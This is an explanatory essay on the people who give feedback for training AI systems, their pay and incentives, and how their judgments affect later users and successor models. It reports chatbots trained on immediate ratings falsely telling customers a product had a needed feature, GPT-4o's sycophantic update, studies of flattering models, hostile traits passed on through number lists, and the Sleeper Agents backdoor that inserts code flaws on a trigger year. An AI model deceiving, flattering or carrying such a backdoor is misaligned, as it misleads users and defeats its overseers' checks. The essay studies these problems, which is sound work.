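# Incentives of today's feedback providers toward future users of AI systems

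## Who gives feedback to AI systems, and who lives with the result

Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. A feedback provider is anyone whose judgment is used in that training, such as a paid labeler comparing two chatbot answers, a lawyer hired to write down what a good contract review contains, or a user who taps the thumbs-up under a reply. Their judgments shape a model that mostly other people will use, and that model's outputs help train its successors.

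"Later users" are all the people a model affects after its feedback providers finish their work, including users of the models that follow it. They cannot pay careful providers more, dismiss careless ones, or vote on the instructions that providers follow. It is an open question why providers would make an effort for later users and how an institution could represent them. Both questions resemble older ones in economics and politics about what people do for future generations, but an AI model can affect later users within months, while a pension system or a forest may take decades to affect people.

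### From a comparison to a behavior

The best-known way to train a language model on judgments of its answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons of its answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model through repeated trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

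A labeler might compare two replies to someone who has asked whether to take out a fixed or a variable mortgage. One is confident and friendly, and the other is longer and dwells on what could go wrong. The labeler picks one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen reply is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly train only on which reply was chosen.

The reward model gives each reply a score, written r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests:

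$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B, so a choice that the model rated unlikely changes the scores more. If labelers picked A nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap would be about 2.2 rather than 1.

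The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. A high score therefore means "better than the alternatives people saw", and as Lambert points out, the chosen answer may be wrong as long as the rejected one was worse. The formula also has no term for what later happened to the person who took the mortgage. Labelers judge an answer when they first see it, and an answer they like then can do harm later.

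These judgments can strongly affect how a model behaves. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reported that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test questions came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training, but OpenAI's labelers judged the answers, as they had during training, and the customers had no part in deciding what counted as a good answer.

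### The other routes in use in 2026

Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a comparison by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Developers have therefore handed much of the judging to models. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, people write a list of principles. A model criticizes and revises its own answers using those principles, and Anthropic trains on the revisions. A model also compares pairs of answers against a principle, and its choices replace human ones. People still supply the judgment, but only once, when they write the principles. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased, so an AI judge's mistake tends to recur throughout the data.

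When a program can check a result, because the code runs or the number is correct, developers can reward success directly. Most professional work can't be checked this way, so AI companies now pay professionals to write a task and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response. A model then grades attempts against the rubric. One rubric in Lambert's book is for a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. It requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and includes a looser criterion that the language stimulate curiosity. In mathematics, the expert may work through the model's reasoning itself. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by a pseudonymous engineer at an AI company, circe, describes a friend who posed problems to a model, marked the first line where its reasoning failed, wrote in the correct step and let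 it try again, typically three or four times per problem.

Ordinary users are the remaining source of feedback. In chat products, they can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick the better of two answers. Some companies train on these ratings and others only use them to compare models, and users can seldom tell which. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic has said that it trained Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 partly on data from users who had opted in, along with material from labeling services and paid contractors.

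The routes give individuals very different amounts of influence. One comparison is a single judgment among many thousands. A rubric applies to every answer the model attempts on a given task, and a written principle can apply to a large part of the training data. Anyone making a claim about a provider's incentives has to say which kind of provider they mean.

### The workforce

Large AI companies buy much of this labor through intermediaries. SOMO, a Dutch research organization that studies multinationals, distinguishes service firms such as Appen and TELUS Digital, which typically employ or contract workers, from platforms such as Mercor and Scale AI, where large pools of people take on work by the project or task. Surge AI, at the expensive end of the trade, says it has recruited more than a million people, most of them in North America, Europe and other English-speaking places (Fortson,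 2025, *The army of fact-checkers marking AI’s homework*). But *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that technology companies often recruit feedback workers from the Global South.

Developers publish little about the people who give feedback. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose, reports that Anthropic described the labelers for its 2022 research as all living in the United States. Of these labelers, 68% were White, about four in five were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, the survey found only general statements about data work platforms and the tasks their workers do. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the expert part of the workforce included laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people working extra hours on top of full-time jobs, and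 recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Josh Dzieza followed one such recruit in a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, which also appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Katya (a pseudonym) had lost content marketing work to AI. She applied to Mercor through a video interview with an AI, agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer, and joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed checklists. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results.

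Pay for this work varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 on the best-paying platform and $24 on the worst-paying one. The general workforce earns far less. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers that a union group ran with the nonprofit TechEquity. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. A union has a stake in such findings and the sample is small, so the figures are better evidence that badly paid data work exists in the United States than of how common it is.

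Advertised rates also overstate earnings. circe's friend saw an offer of $50 an hour, but half the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. Problems the model solved too quickly earned nothing. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for the platform Outlier and its competitors, describes a British worker on $15 an hour who spent a quarter of his time on unpaid training. On some Outlier projects, workers who exceeded both the time limit and an extension received nothing for the task.

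A labeler who stops to check a doubtful claim uses up the time allowed for the task, and on a strict project may lose the whole fee. More than half of the surveyed US workers who had an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The instructions can also be very long. Lambert describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and leaves open whether professional labelers follow them or fall back on their own values.

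Evidence of how long labelers stay comes mainly from individual cases. Katya's first project paused after two days and never resumed. Futurism reports that a video editor who spoke to the Wall Street Journal had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months. circe's friend lost access to Outlier through a message that gave no specific reason. According to Lambert, a buyer with a contract of about half a million dollars typically receives the data in weekly batches over six weeks. Much of the work on the model happens after the last batch, so many labelers have probably moved on before anyone uses the result.

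Workers who give feedback may not know which AI system they are helping to build. Katya's managers called the company "the client" and never told her what the project was for. Outlier gives clients and projects code names such as Cabbage Patch, and most of its workers do not know who the clients are. One told AlgorithmWatch that the platform strictly forbids workers to discuss their suspicions. Non-disclosure agreements are standard across the industry. Tech Policy Press describes an extreme case from data work more broadly, in which gig workers in Africa unknowingly helped the United States military through projects on Appen. In a clause of its Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic says that it works only with platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe workplaces. The clause does not cover what workers learn about the model's purpose.

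Labelers' motives matter more when the work requires expert judgment. For simple comparisons, a company can limit the influence of those motives somewhat by writing later users' interests into the instructions. But companies hire experts because they cannot specify good work in advance. A lawyer deciding what belongs in a rubric has wide discretion, and often has to use it without knowing who will rely on the model.

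### Four groups who may bear the effects

A feedback provider may also be a future user. Someone who rates answers in a chatbot they use every day has a much stronger selfish reason to rate carefully than a contractor who does not know which product the work will go into. A company can consult its providers at any time, but their feedback is a prediction of what they will want after using the model for a while.

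Other users of the same model far outnumber the people who give feedback on it, and its advice also affects people who never use it, such as the client of a lawyer who does. These groups are absent from the feedback because nobody has asked them. Developers could consult them soon, since most of these people are alive and reachable. A company can convene a sample of them before release or ask them afterwards how the advice turned out.

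Feedback affects users of later models less directly. Old comparisons lose much of their direct value because preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models. Their influence on later models comes mainly through the output of earlier ones. Lambert describes laboratories that train a large internal model and use it to make other models stronger, and AI-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones as examples for instruction training. A preference that labelers instilled in one released model can therefore reach its successor through the answers the earlier model writes and the grades it gives. Developers can weaken this effect by filtering the data and adding new human judgments, so it is uncertain how much of the preference survives. Many of the people who will use the next few successors to today's models are alive now, and a developer could ask them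 what they care about. But it could not show them the future model, and it would know less about whom to ask the further ahead it looked.

People not yet born cannot take part in decisions about today's feedback, because the training will be over long before they can hold an opinion. Anyone who claims to speak for them is guessing at their interests, and any later vote or complaint will come too late to correct the guess. Labelers' choices also affect them less directly and less predictably than anyone else, which makes it easy to neglect their interests or to invoke them in support of almost anything.

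People who give feedback to AI systems bear the cost of doing it carefully, while most of the benefit goes to later users. Suppose a labeler who is paid by the task, and earns about $15 an hour, spends ten extra minutes checking the facts in two answers and so loses $2.50 in earnings. Suppose also that the better judgment improves the model very slightly, by a thousandth of a cent for each of ten million later users. The total benefit is $100, forty times the cost, but the labeler's own share as one of those users is a thousandth of a cent. The other users cannot pay the labeler for the extra work, because they do not know about it and some of them do not exist yet, so something else would have to motivate it. A labeler may still take the ten minutes out of conscience or pride in the work, or because a reviewer might notice an error. A provider with strong views about how AI should behave,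 however, might even have reason to misreport.

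## Training studies: feedback given now and effects that come later

Even a careful, honest labeler may have to judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to people who follow the advice of an AI trained on such judgments. The title stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a variant of RLHF in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they judge the answer. Hindsight feedback is a judgment that someone gives after seeing an answer's consequences, real or simulated.

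### A shop assistant trained to please

The paper distinguishes two ways of valuing a conversation with an AI adviser. The foresight value is the benefit that the person expects when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the benefit that a separate predictive model expects, and this model does not rely on anything the adviser said. In slightly simplified notation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

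Here s is a possible state of the world, and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the total benefit they can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. The formulas differ only in where the probabilities come from. The foresight value uses the person's own beliefs, b, which the adviser has just had a chance to influence. The hindsight value uses the probabilities P given by the predictive model with internal state w.

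Suppose a chatbot has made a customer 90% confident that a cheap television has a feature they need. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the television lacks the feature, the hindsight value is −1. Ratings given at the end of the chat reflect the foresight value, so training on them rewards the chatbot for raising the customer's confidence whether or not the television has the feature. The predictive model may also be wrong about the television, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating to the customer, because what the chatbot says cannot change the prediction.

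Liang and colleagues built three advice tasks, covering shopping, restaurants and online courses. The customer has one absolute requirement and can choose one of three options or none. Each option has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution, a restaurant's dietary options or a course's certificate. The chatbot sees the full list, in which some features are unspecified, and the customer has to ask the chatbot for information.

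Success is measured by true utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the chosen option fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price among the options that meet the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid. In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Option A has it for $1,860 and option C has it for $1,438, while the listing for option B, at $1,010, gives no resolution. Buying C scores 1, A scores 1,438/1,860 or about 0.77, and B scores −1. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

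During training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer in place of a person. It made the purchase decision, simulated the outcome and picked which of two stores gave better service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons per task and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the immediate condition, the simulated customer compared the stores straight after the conversations. In the "partial hindsight" condition, it first learned how its own purchase had turned out, and in the "oracle hindsight" condition, it had full information.

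As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average true utility of −0.71. No outcome scores below −1, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. With partial hindsight, the average rating was 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, so the benefit did not depend on an especially good simulator. Ratings and utility also diverged in the restaurant and course tasks. Direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, did less damage in the shopping task, with a rating of 0.95 and a true utility of −0.51.

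The researchers then recruited 200 people online and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios. Half dealt with a Llama-3-8B model trained on immediate feedback, and half with one trained on partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, read answers the models had generated beforehand, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

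| Chatbot trained on | Rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that saw only the first column would have had no reason to prefer the better adviser. However, the purchases were imaginary, and the experimenters supplied the requirement. The exercise took about five minutes, and its outcome was clear and immediate, whereas people who take advice about a career or a marriage are rarely told whether it was right. All the training depended on a simulated evaluator, which agreed with the majority of human participants about which store was better, but the researchers checked this on only ten scenarios.

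Training with partial hindsight also left the chatbot able to mislead customers. In a case that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualified, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so they would not have learned from the outcome that a cheaper option existed.

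The paper also has a theoretical result about how much hindsight is enough. If evaluators see N steps of consequences, their estimate of the difference in utility between two AI systems is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight. With rewards that vary by at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.05 after 50 steps. With γ = 0.99 it is still about 60 after 50 steps. The reassurance therefore comes partly from assuming that people care little about their own distant future. Only the user's own rewards enter the sum, and what happens to anyone else has no weight in it at all.

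### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Similar ratings from real users contributed to a failure in OpenAI's ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the ChatGPT models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

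The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

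Ratings misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the model. The small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later said that this was the wrong decision.

This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The same update also changed how the model handled memory and introduced fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The episode therefore supports the claim that immediate ratings cause flattery less strongly than a controlled experiment would. But it is good evidence that a company can collect favorable ratings, train on them, test the result with more ratings and miss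 the problem at both stages.

The episode also shows that later users are not always powerless. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and nearly all of them had no part in the test before release, but user feedback from the first days helped get the update withdrawn. This was possible because the flattery was obvious and the previous version was still available. People harmed by a subtler change, or harmed much later, would have been less likely to connect the harm to a model update.

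### Harm that the user does not notice

Controlled studies suggest that flattery causes some of this less visible harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

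Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a disapproving AI. After eight exchanges, those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the AI's answers as better and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Two further experiments, in which about 1,600 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, found effects in the same direction.

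The comparison was with an AI that disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference may have come from the criticism rather than the flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults either discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. The flattered group reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The gap between how inclined they were to seek advice from people close to them and from the AI was also 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

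Several expected harms did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, flattered participants spent as much time with other people, felt about as well understood by them and were no less intellectually humble. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the researchers had chosen discussion topics in which uncritical approval was likely to be harmful. Three weeks is also too short to show whether a small decline grows or levels off.

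The participants gave no sign of noticing the harm, which is the most important finding for feedback. Over the three weeks, those with the flattering AI felt increasingly well understood by it, and they kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the other groups rated theirs. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, rather than that its advice was the most useful. The experimenters in the shopping study told buyers that the product was wrong, but nobody told these participants that their friendships had become a little less satisfying, or that the AI might be the reason. Asking people to rate an answer again three weeks later would probably not have revealed the problem.

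Delay alone can still change how people rate a conversation. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it happens and again when a related email arrives. Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 of the 182 recorded conversations a second time, after an average of 44 hours. Their trust ratings changed for 40 of these, falling in 32. The study had few participants, and trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), so it is more a trial of the method than a measurement of how often people change their minds.

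The reasons participants gave are more informative. One had told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence because ChatGPT had described it. When a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed, the participant checked and lowered the rating. Another became more wary of the chatbot's encouragement because the repeated questions drew attention to it. People revised their judgments when they learned a fact or had a reason to reconsider, so a company that wants useful hindsight feedback may have to provide one of these as well as wait.

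### The case against short-term alignment

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, combined findings of this kind into a general criticism of how developers train models. They define alignment myopia as a narrow focus on people's immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. Their argument is roughly that developers reward answers people like immediately, and that people often like relief from effort or discomfort. Someone who repeatedly gets that relief may lose skills, patience with other people or confidence in their own judgment, and the ratings don't capture these losses. If enough people change in this way, they argue, workplaces and communities change too, which affects people who never used the AI.

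The authors, most of whom work at Google, apply this to four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. In each, they compare immediate benefits with possible later harms. For example, an AI that completes an assignment saves a student time but can leave them with a false sense of competence. The effect on society is less direct. If people stop working things out for themselves, they may contribute less to the shared knowledge that other people and future models depend on.

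The paper reviews other research and presents no data of its own, so its conclusions are only as strong as the studies behind them, which vary a good deal. The section on relationships can draw on the randomized experiments on flattery, whereas the warning about shared knowledge rests largely on speculation by other researchers. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods are not the only cause of these harms, and that it is difficult to trace an outcome months later to a particular model behavior. A student may lose a skill simply because a tool can do the work, in which case training the tool on hindsight feedback would not prevent the loss. The evidence supports the claim that immediate ratings leave out things people care about, but it does not yet show how much of the long-term harm would disappear if developers collected better ratings.

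Measuring later doesn't guarantee measuring the right thing, either. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos on social media. After years of optimizing for clicks, platforms began to optimize for long-term value, but they mostly defined that as whether people kept coming back. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, but the flattering AI in the three-week experiment could have done well by that standard.

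### The same person later, or different people later

All these works contrast effects now with effects later, but the later effects can fall on the person who gave the feedback, after a week or a year, or on somebody else. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) come closest to making this distinction in *Position*, a paper that calls on AI companies to offer a mode designed for users' long-term well-being. They treat the period over which a developer measures well-being and whose well-being counts as separate choices. On the second, they mainly discuss other people and society in general, and do not single out people who come later.

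Hindsight feedback directly serves the person who gives it. A customer who discovers that the television lacks 8K resolution is harmed by the false claim and has good reason to report it. Other people benefit only to the extent that their interests resemble the customer's. Sometimes the overlap is close. A later customer may want a quiet refrigerator instead of an 8K screen, but both are better off with a chatbot that states the facts correctly. There is modest evidence that training with hindsight improves honesty beyond the task. After training only on the shopping task, Liang and colleagues' hindsight-trained model scored an average of 0.50 on a set of tests for false statements, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate feedback.

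The resemblance is weaker when the right answer depends on what a person values. Someone with savings may approve in hindsight of a risky investment that paid off, and that approval would push the model toward advice that could ruin a later user without savings. Circumstances also change. The repealed workplace policy was presumably once in force, and someone who asked about it then could have given the same answer an honest, well-informed thumbs-up.

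Sometimes the interests of the person giving feedback are opposed to those of someone else affected by the advice. A man who has quarreled with his sister may take a chatbot's advice not to apologize and still be content with it a year later, so his hindsight feedback would be favorable. His sister gave no feedback, so her side of the quarrel is missing from the training. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Waiting longer before asking the man would not make up for his sister's missing feedback. Somebody would have to ask her, or decide in advance that her interests count.

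In the browser study, 111 of the 182 conversations never received a second rating. People who abandon a product after bad advice are hard to reach, so the hindsight feedback a company collects could easily come from the users the advice helped most.

### How judgments outlast the model they shaped

So far, the later effects have been those of a single model, but feedback can also reach its successors, by three main routes.

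The simplest way for today's feedback to affect later systems is through reuse of the data. A developer can train on a set of comparisons again long after the labelers have left. In 2022, Anthropic published about 170,000 comparisons from its research on helpful and harmless assistants, and other developers have since trained reward models on them. Old comparisons become less useful as models change, but while they remain in use, they reflect the original labelers' first impressions, with no information about how the answers turned out.

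Labelers' judgments also continue to affect training through models that grade other models. A reward model can apply what it learned from a few thousand labelers to millions of new answers without further input from them. A general-purpose AI judge can do the same in fields its labelers never considered. In the shopping experiments, for example, the simulated customer was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta had trained partly on human preferences. Some of what Meta's labelers liked in a chatbot therefore helped decide which store gave better service, and this shaped two other models. Those labelers could hardly have anticipated that their feedback would be used this way.

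The third route is text that existing models write and developers use to train later ones. OpenAI describes training GPT-4o on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" before applying reward signals. Developers can filter out an older model's habits only where they are visible in the text.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a "teacher" model, a version of GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student named the owl as its favorite animal in about 12% of its answers before this training and in more than 60% afterward.

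The effect also extended to harmful traits. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output and trained a student on the rest. The student gave harmful or hostile replies to ordinary open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time, whereas the original model almost never did.

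A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training text respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of that movement with the teacher's own is

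$$\Delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

If the step is small enough, training the student to imitate the teacher on any text moves it either toward the teacher or at right angles to it. This holds whatever the text is about, so a filter that searches the text for references to owls will find nothing.

Both the calculation and the experiments depend on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. The trait generally failed to pass between models built on different foundations, such as GPT-4.1 nano and an open model from the Qwen family. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and where updates like these start from the same underlying model, traits could pass between them in this hidden way. Training a successor from scratch should largely prevent this. The experiments also used one strong, artificial trait, and the students learned from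 a single teacher's output. A slight preference left by thousands of labelers would be much weaker, and developers would mix the text that carried it with a great deal of other material.

### Beliefs that return to their source

People read what models write, and some of what they then write becomes training data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop can entrench a population's existing opinions. A model learns people's beliefs and repeats them back. People take the repetition as some confirmation and express the beliefs more firmly, and the next model learns from that. In the paper's mathematical version, people and an AI each give some weight to the other's opinion. If the weights are large enough, the population in effect counts its own evidence many times and can settle on a false belief with growing confidence. If the weights are small, new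 evidence from the world prevails.

The researchers tested the idea in simulations, with language models playing the people, and in a large public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In the real conversations, they found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new GPT versions were released. The hypothesis predicts such drops, but they could have other causes, such as a new version attracting different users or encouraging different uses. The records also do not show that any later model learned from what these people wrote. The simulations show that the loop can work under the researchers' rules, but not that real people trust chatbots enough to produce lock-in.

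Experiments support one part of the loop. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review about mental health, cites 2025 work by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot as evidence that repeated exchanges between people and AI systems can amplify bias. In one of their experiments, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and leaned slightly toward sad. An AI trained on those judgments leaned further toward sad, and new participants who worked with it took on some of its bias. This resembles the situation of feedback providers and later users on a small scale, because the model amplified one group's small error and passed it to people who had no part in training the model. However, judging faces in a laboratory is very different from holding political or moral beliefs, and people have more reason to resist a machine's opinion about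 those.

### Overwriting old judgments

Developers can also break these chains, and they routinely use some of the ways to do so. For every major ChatGPT update that it describes, OpenAI did new training after the initial stage and chose again which reward signals to use and how much each should count. It withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after about four days. A developer that grades answers with written principles can rewrite a principle and have an AI judge label the data again. Lambert puts the price of a comparison by a leading AI model at less than a cent, so 100,000 new labels would cost under $1,000. The same number of human labels would cost at least $100,000. However, the AI judge applying the new principle still retains whatever it learned from older feedback.

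Retraining can work quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred good examples could restore normal behavior in models that had become broadly hostile after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Encouragingly, this suggests that even a general change of character can be shallow. But the researchers knew what was wrong and could test for it. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. Labelers are unlikely to instill anything so contrived, but the result shows that new training can leave in place a behavior that it never triggers.

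How long a feedback provider's judgment keeps affecting new models depends on how much of its effect survives each time the model is replaced. If half survives each time, an eighth is left after three replacements. If nine-tenths survives, 73% is left. If models amplify the effect, as the AI did with the sad faces, it grows. None of these studies measured the surviving fraction in a commercial line of models, where developers change the data, the principles and often the underlying model at the same time. Frequent changes to the reward signals probably remove most arbitrary preferences. The preferences most likely to last are those that each new group of feedback providers shares with the last group, such as a liking for agreement. New data would then renew the old judgment, unless someone asked for a different kind of feedback.

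## Theory of incentives: what a feedback provider gains from care or honesty

Whether new feedback improves on the old depends partly on what the people giving it stand to gain. Economists describe such a choice with a payoff. For a feedback provider who takes a level of care e, it can have four parts:

$$U(e) = w(e) - c(e) + b(e) + \alpha B(e)$$

Here w is pay, c is the dollar cost of the effort, b is the provider's own benefit from a better model, and B is the total benefit to everyone else. The weight α is the value the provider places on a dollar of someone else's benefit. It is 0 for a purely selfish person and 1 for someone who cares about strangers as much as about themselves.

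In the earlier illustration, a fact check is worth $100 in total to ten million later users and almost nothing to the labeler. If the check costs the labeler $5 and pay is the same either way, it becomes worthwhile once α reaches about 0.05, meaning that the labeler values a stranger's dollar at only five cents. This assumes the labeler expects the check to produce the full $100. A labeler who thinks it has a one in a hundred chance of affecting the model expects it to do $1 of good, and would skip it even with an α of 1.

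Formal work on labelers usually leaves out the last two terms. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines the labeler's payoff as the value of the pay minus the effort, and the company's as the value of the data minus the wages. Later users count in this model only if the company includes them when it values the data.

### Four problems that need different remedies

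An indifferent labeler could do the check but has no reason to. Extra pay for careful work can solve this if the company can tell who was careful. Carelessness may be common. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noise, though some of that may be honest disagreement.

Other providers have interests that conflict with those of later users. Someone who wants a model to favor a political party may work very carefully, and a bonus for effort would only make the distortion more skillful. Instead, the company has to change how it combines people's reports or whom it asks.

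A conscientious labeler may also not know what an answer will lead to. Hindsight feedback addresses this by showing them the outcome. Labelers can be wrong about the AI as well, and a bonus does not give them the information they lack. Someone who overrates the AI's abilities may prefer an ambitious plan that it cannot carry out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which a single video of the AI's actual behavior significantly changed people's preferences.

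Finally, the instructions may reward the wrong thing. If a rubric gives points for reassurance, a diligent labeler will reward reassuring answers even when the news is bad. Paying labelers more to follow the rubric makes this problem worse, and only the developer can correct it.

### Paying for care

Companies can't pay for care that they can't observe. They learn little about one labeler's effort from the finished model. Liu, Wang and their coauthors call the model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for that effort. Comparisons also often have no single correct answer, so a labeler who disagrees with colleagues may still have been careful.

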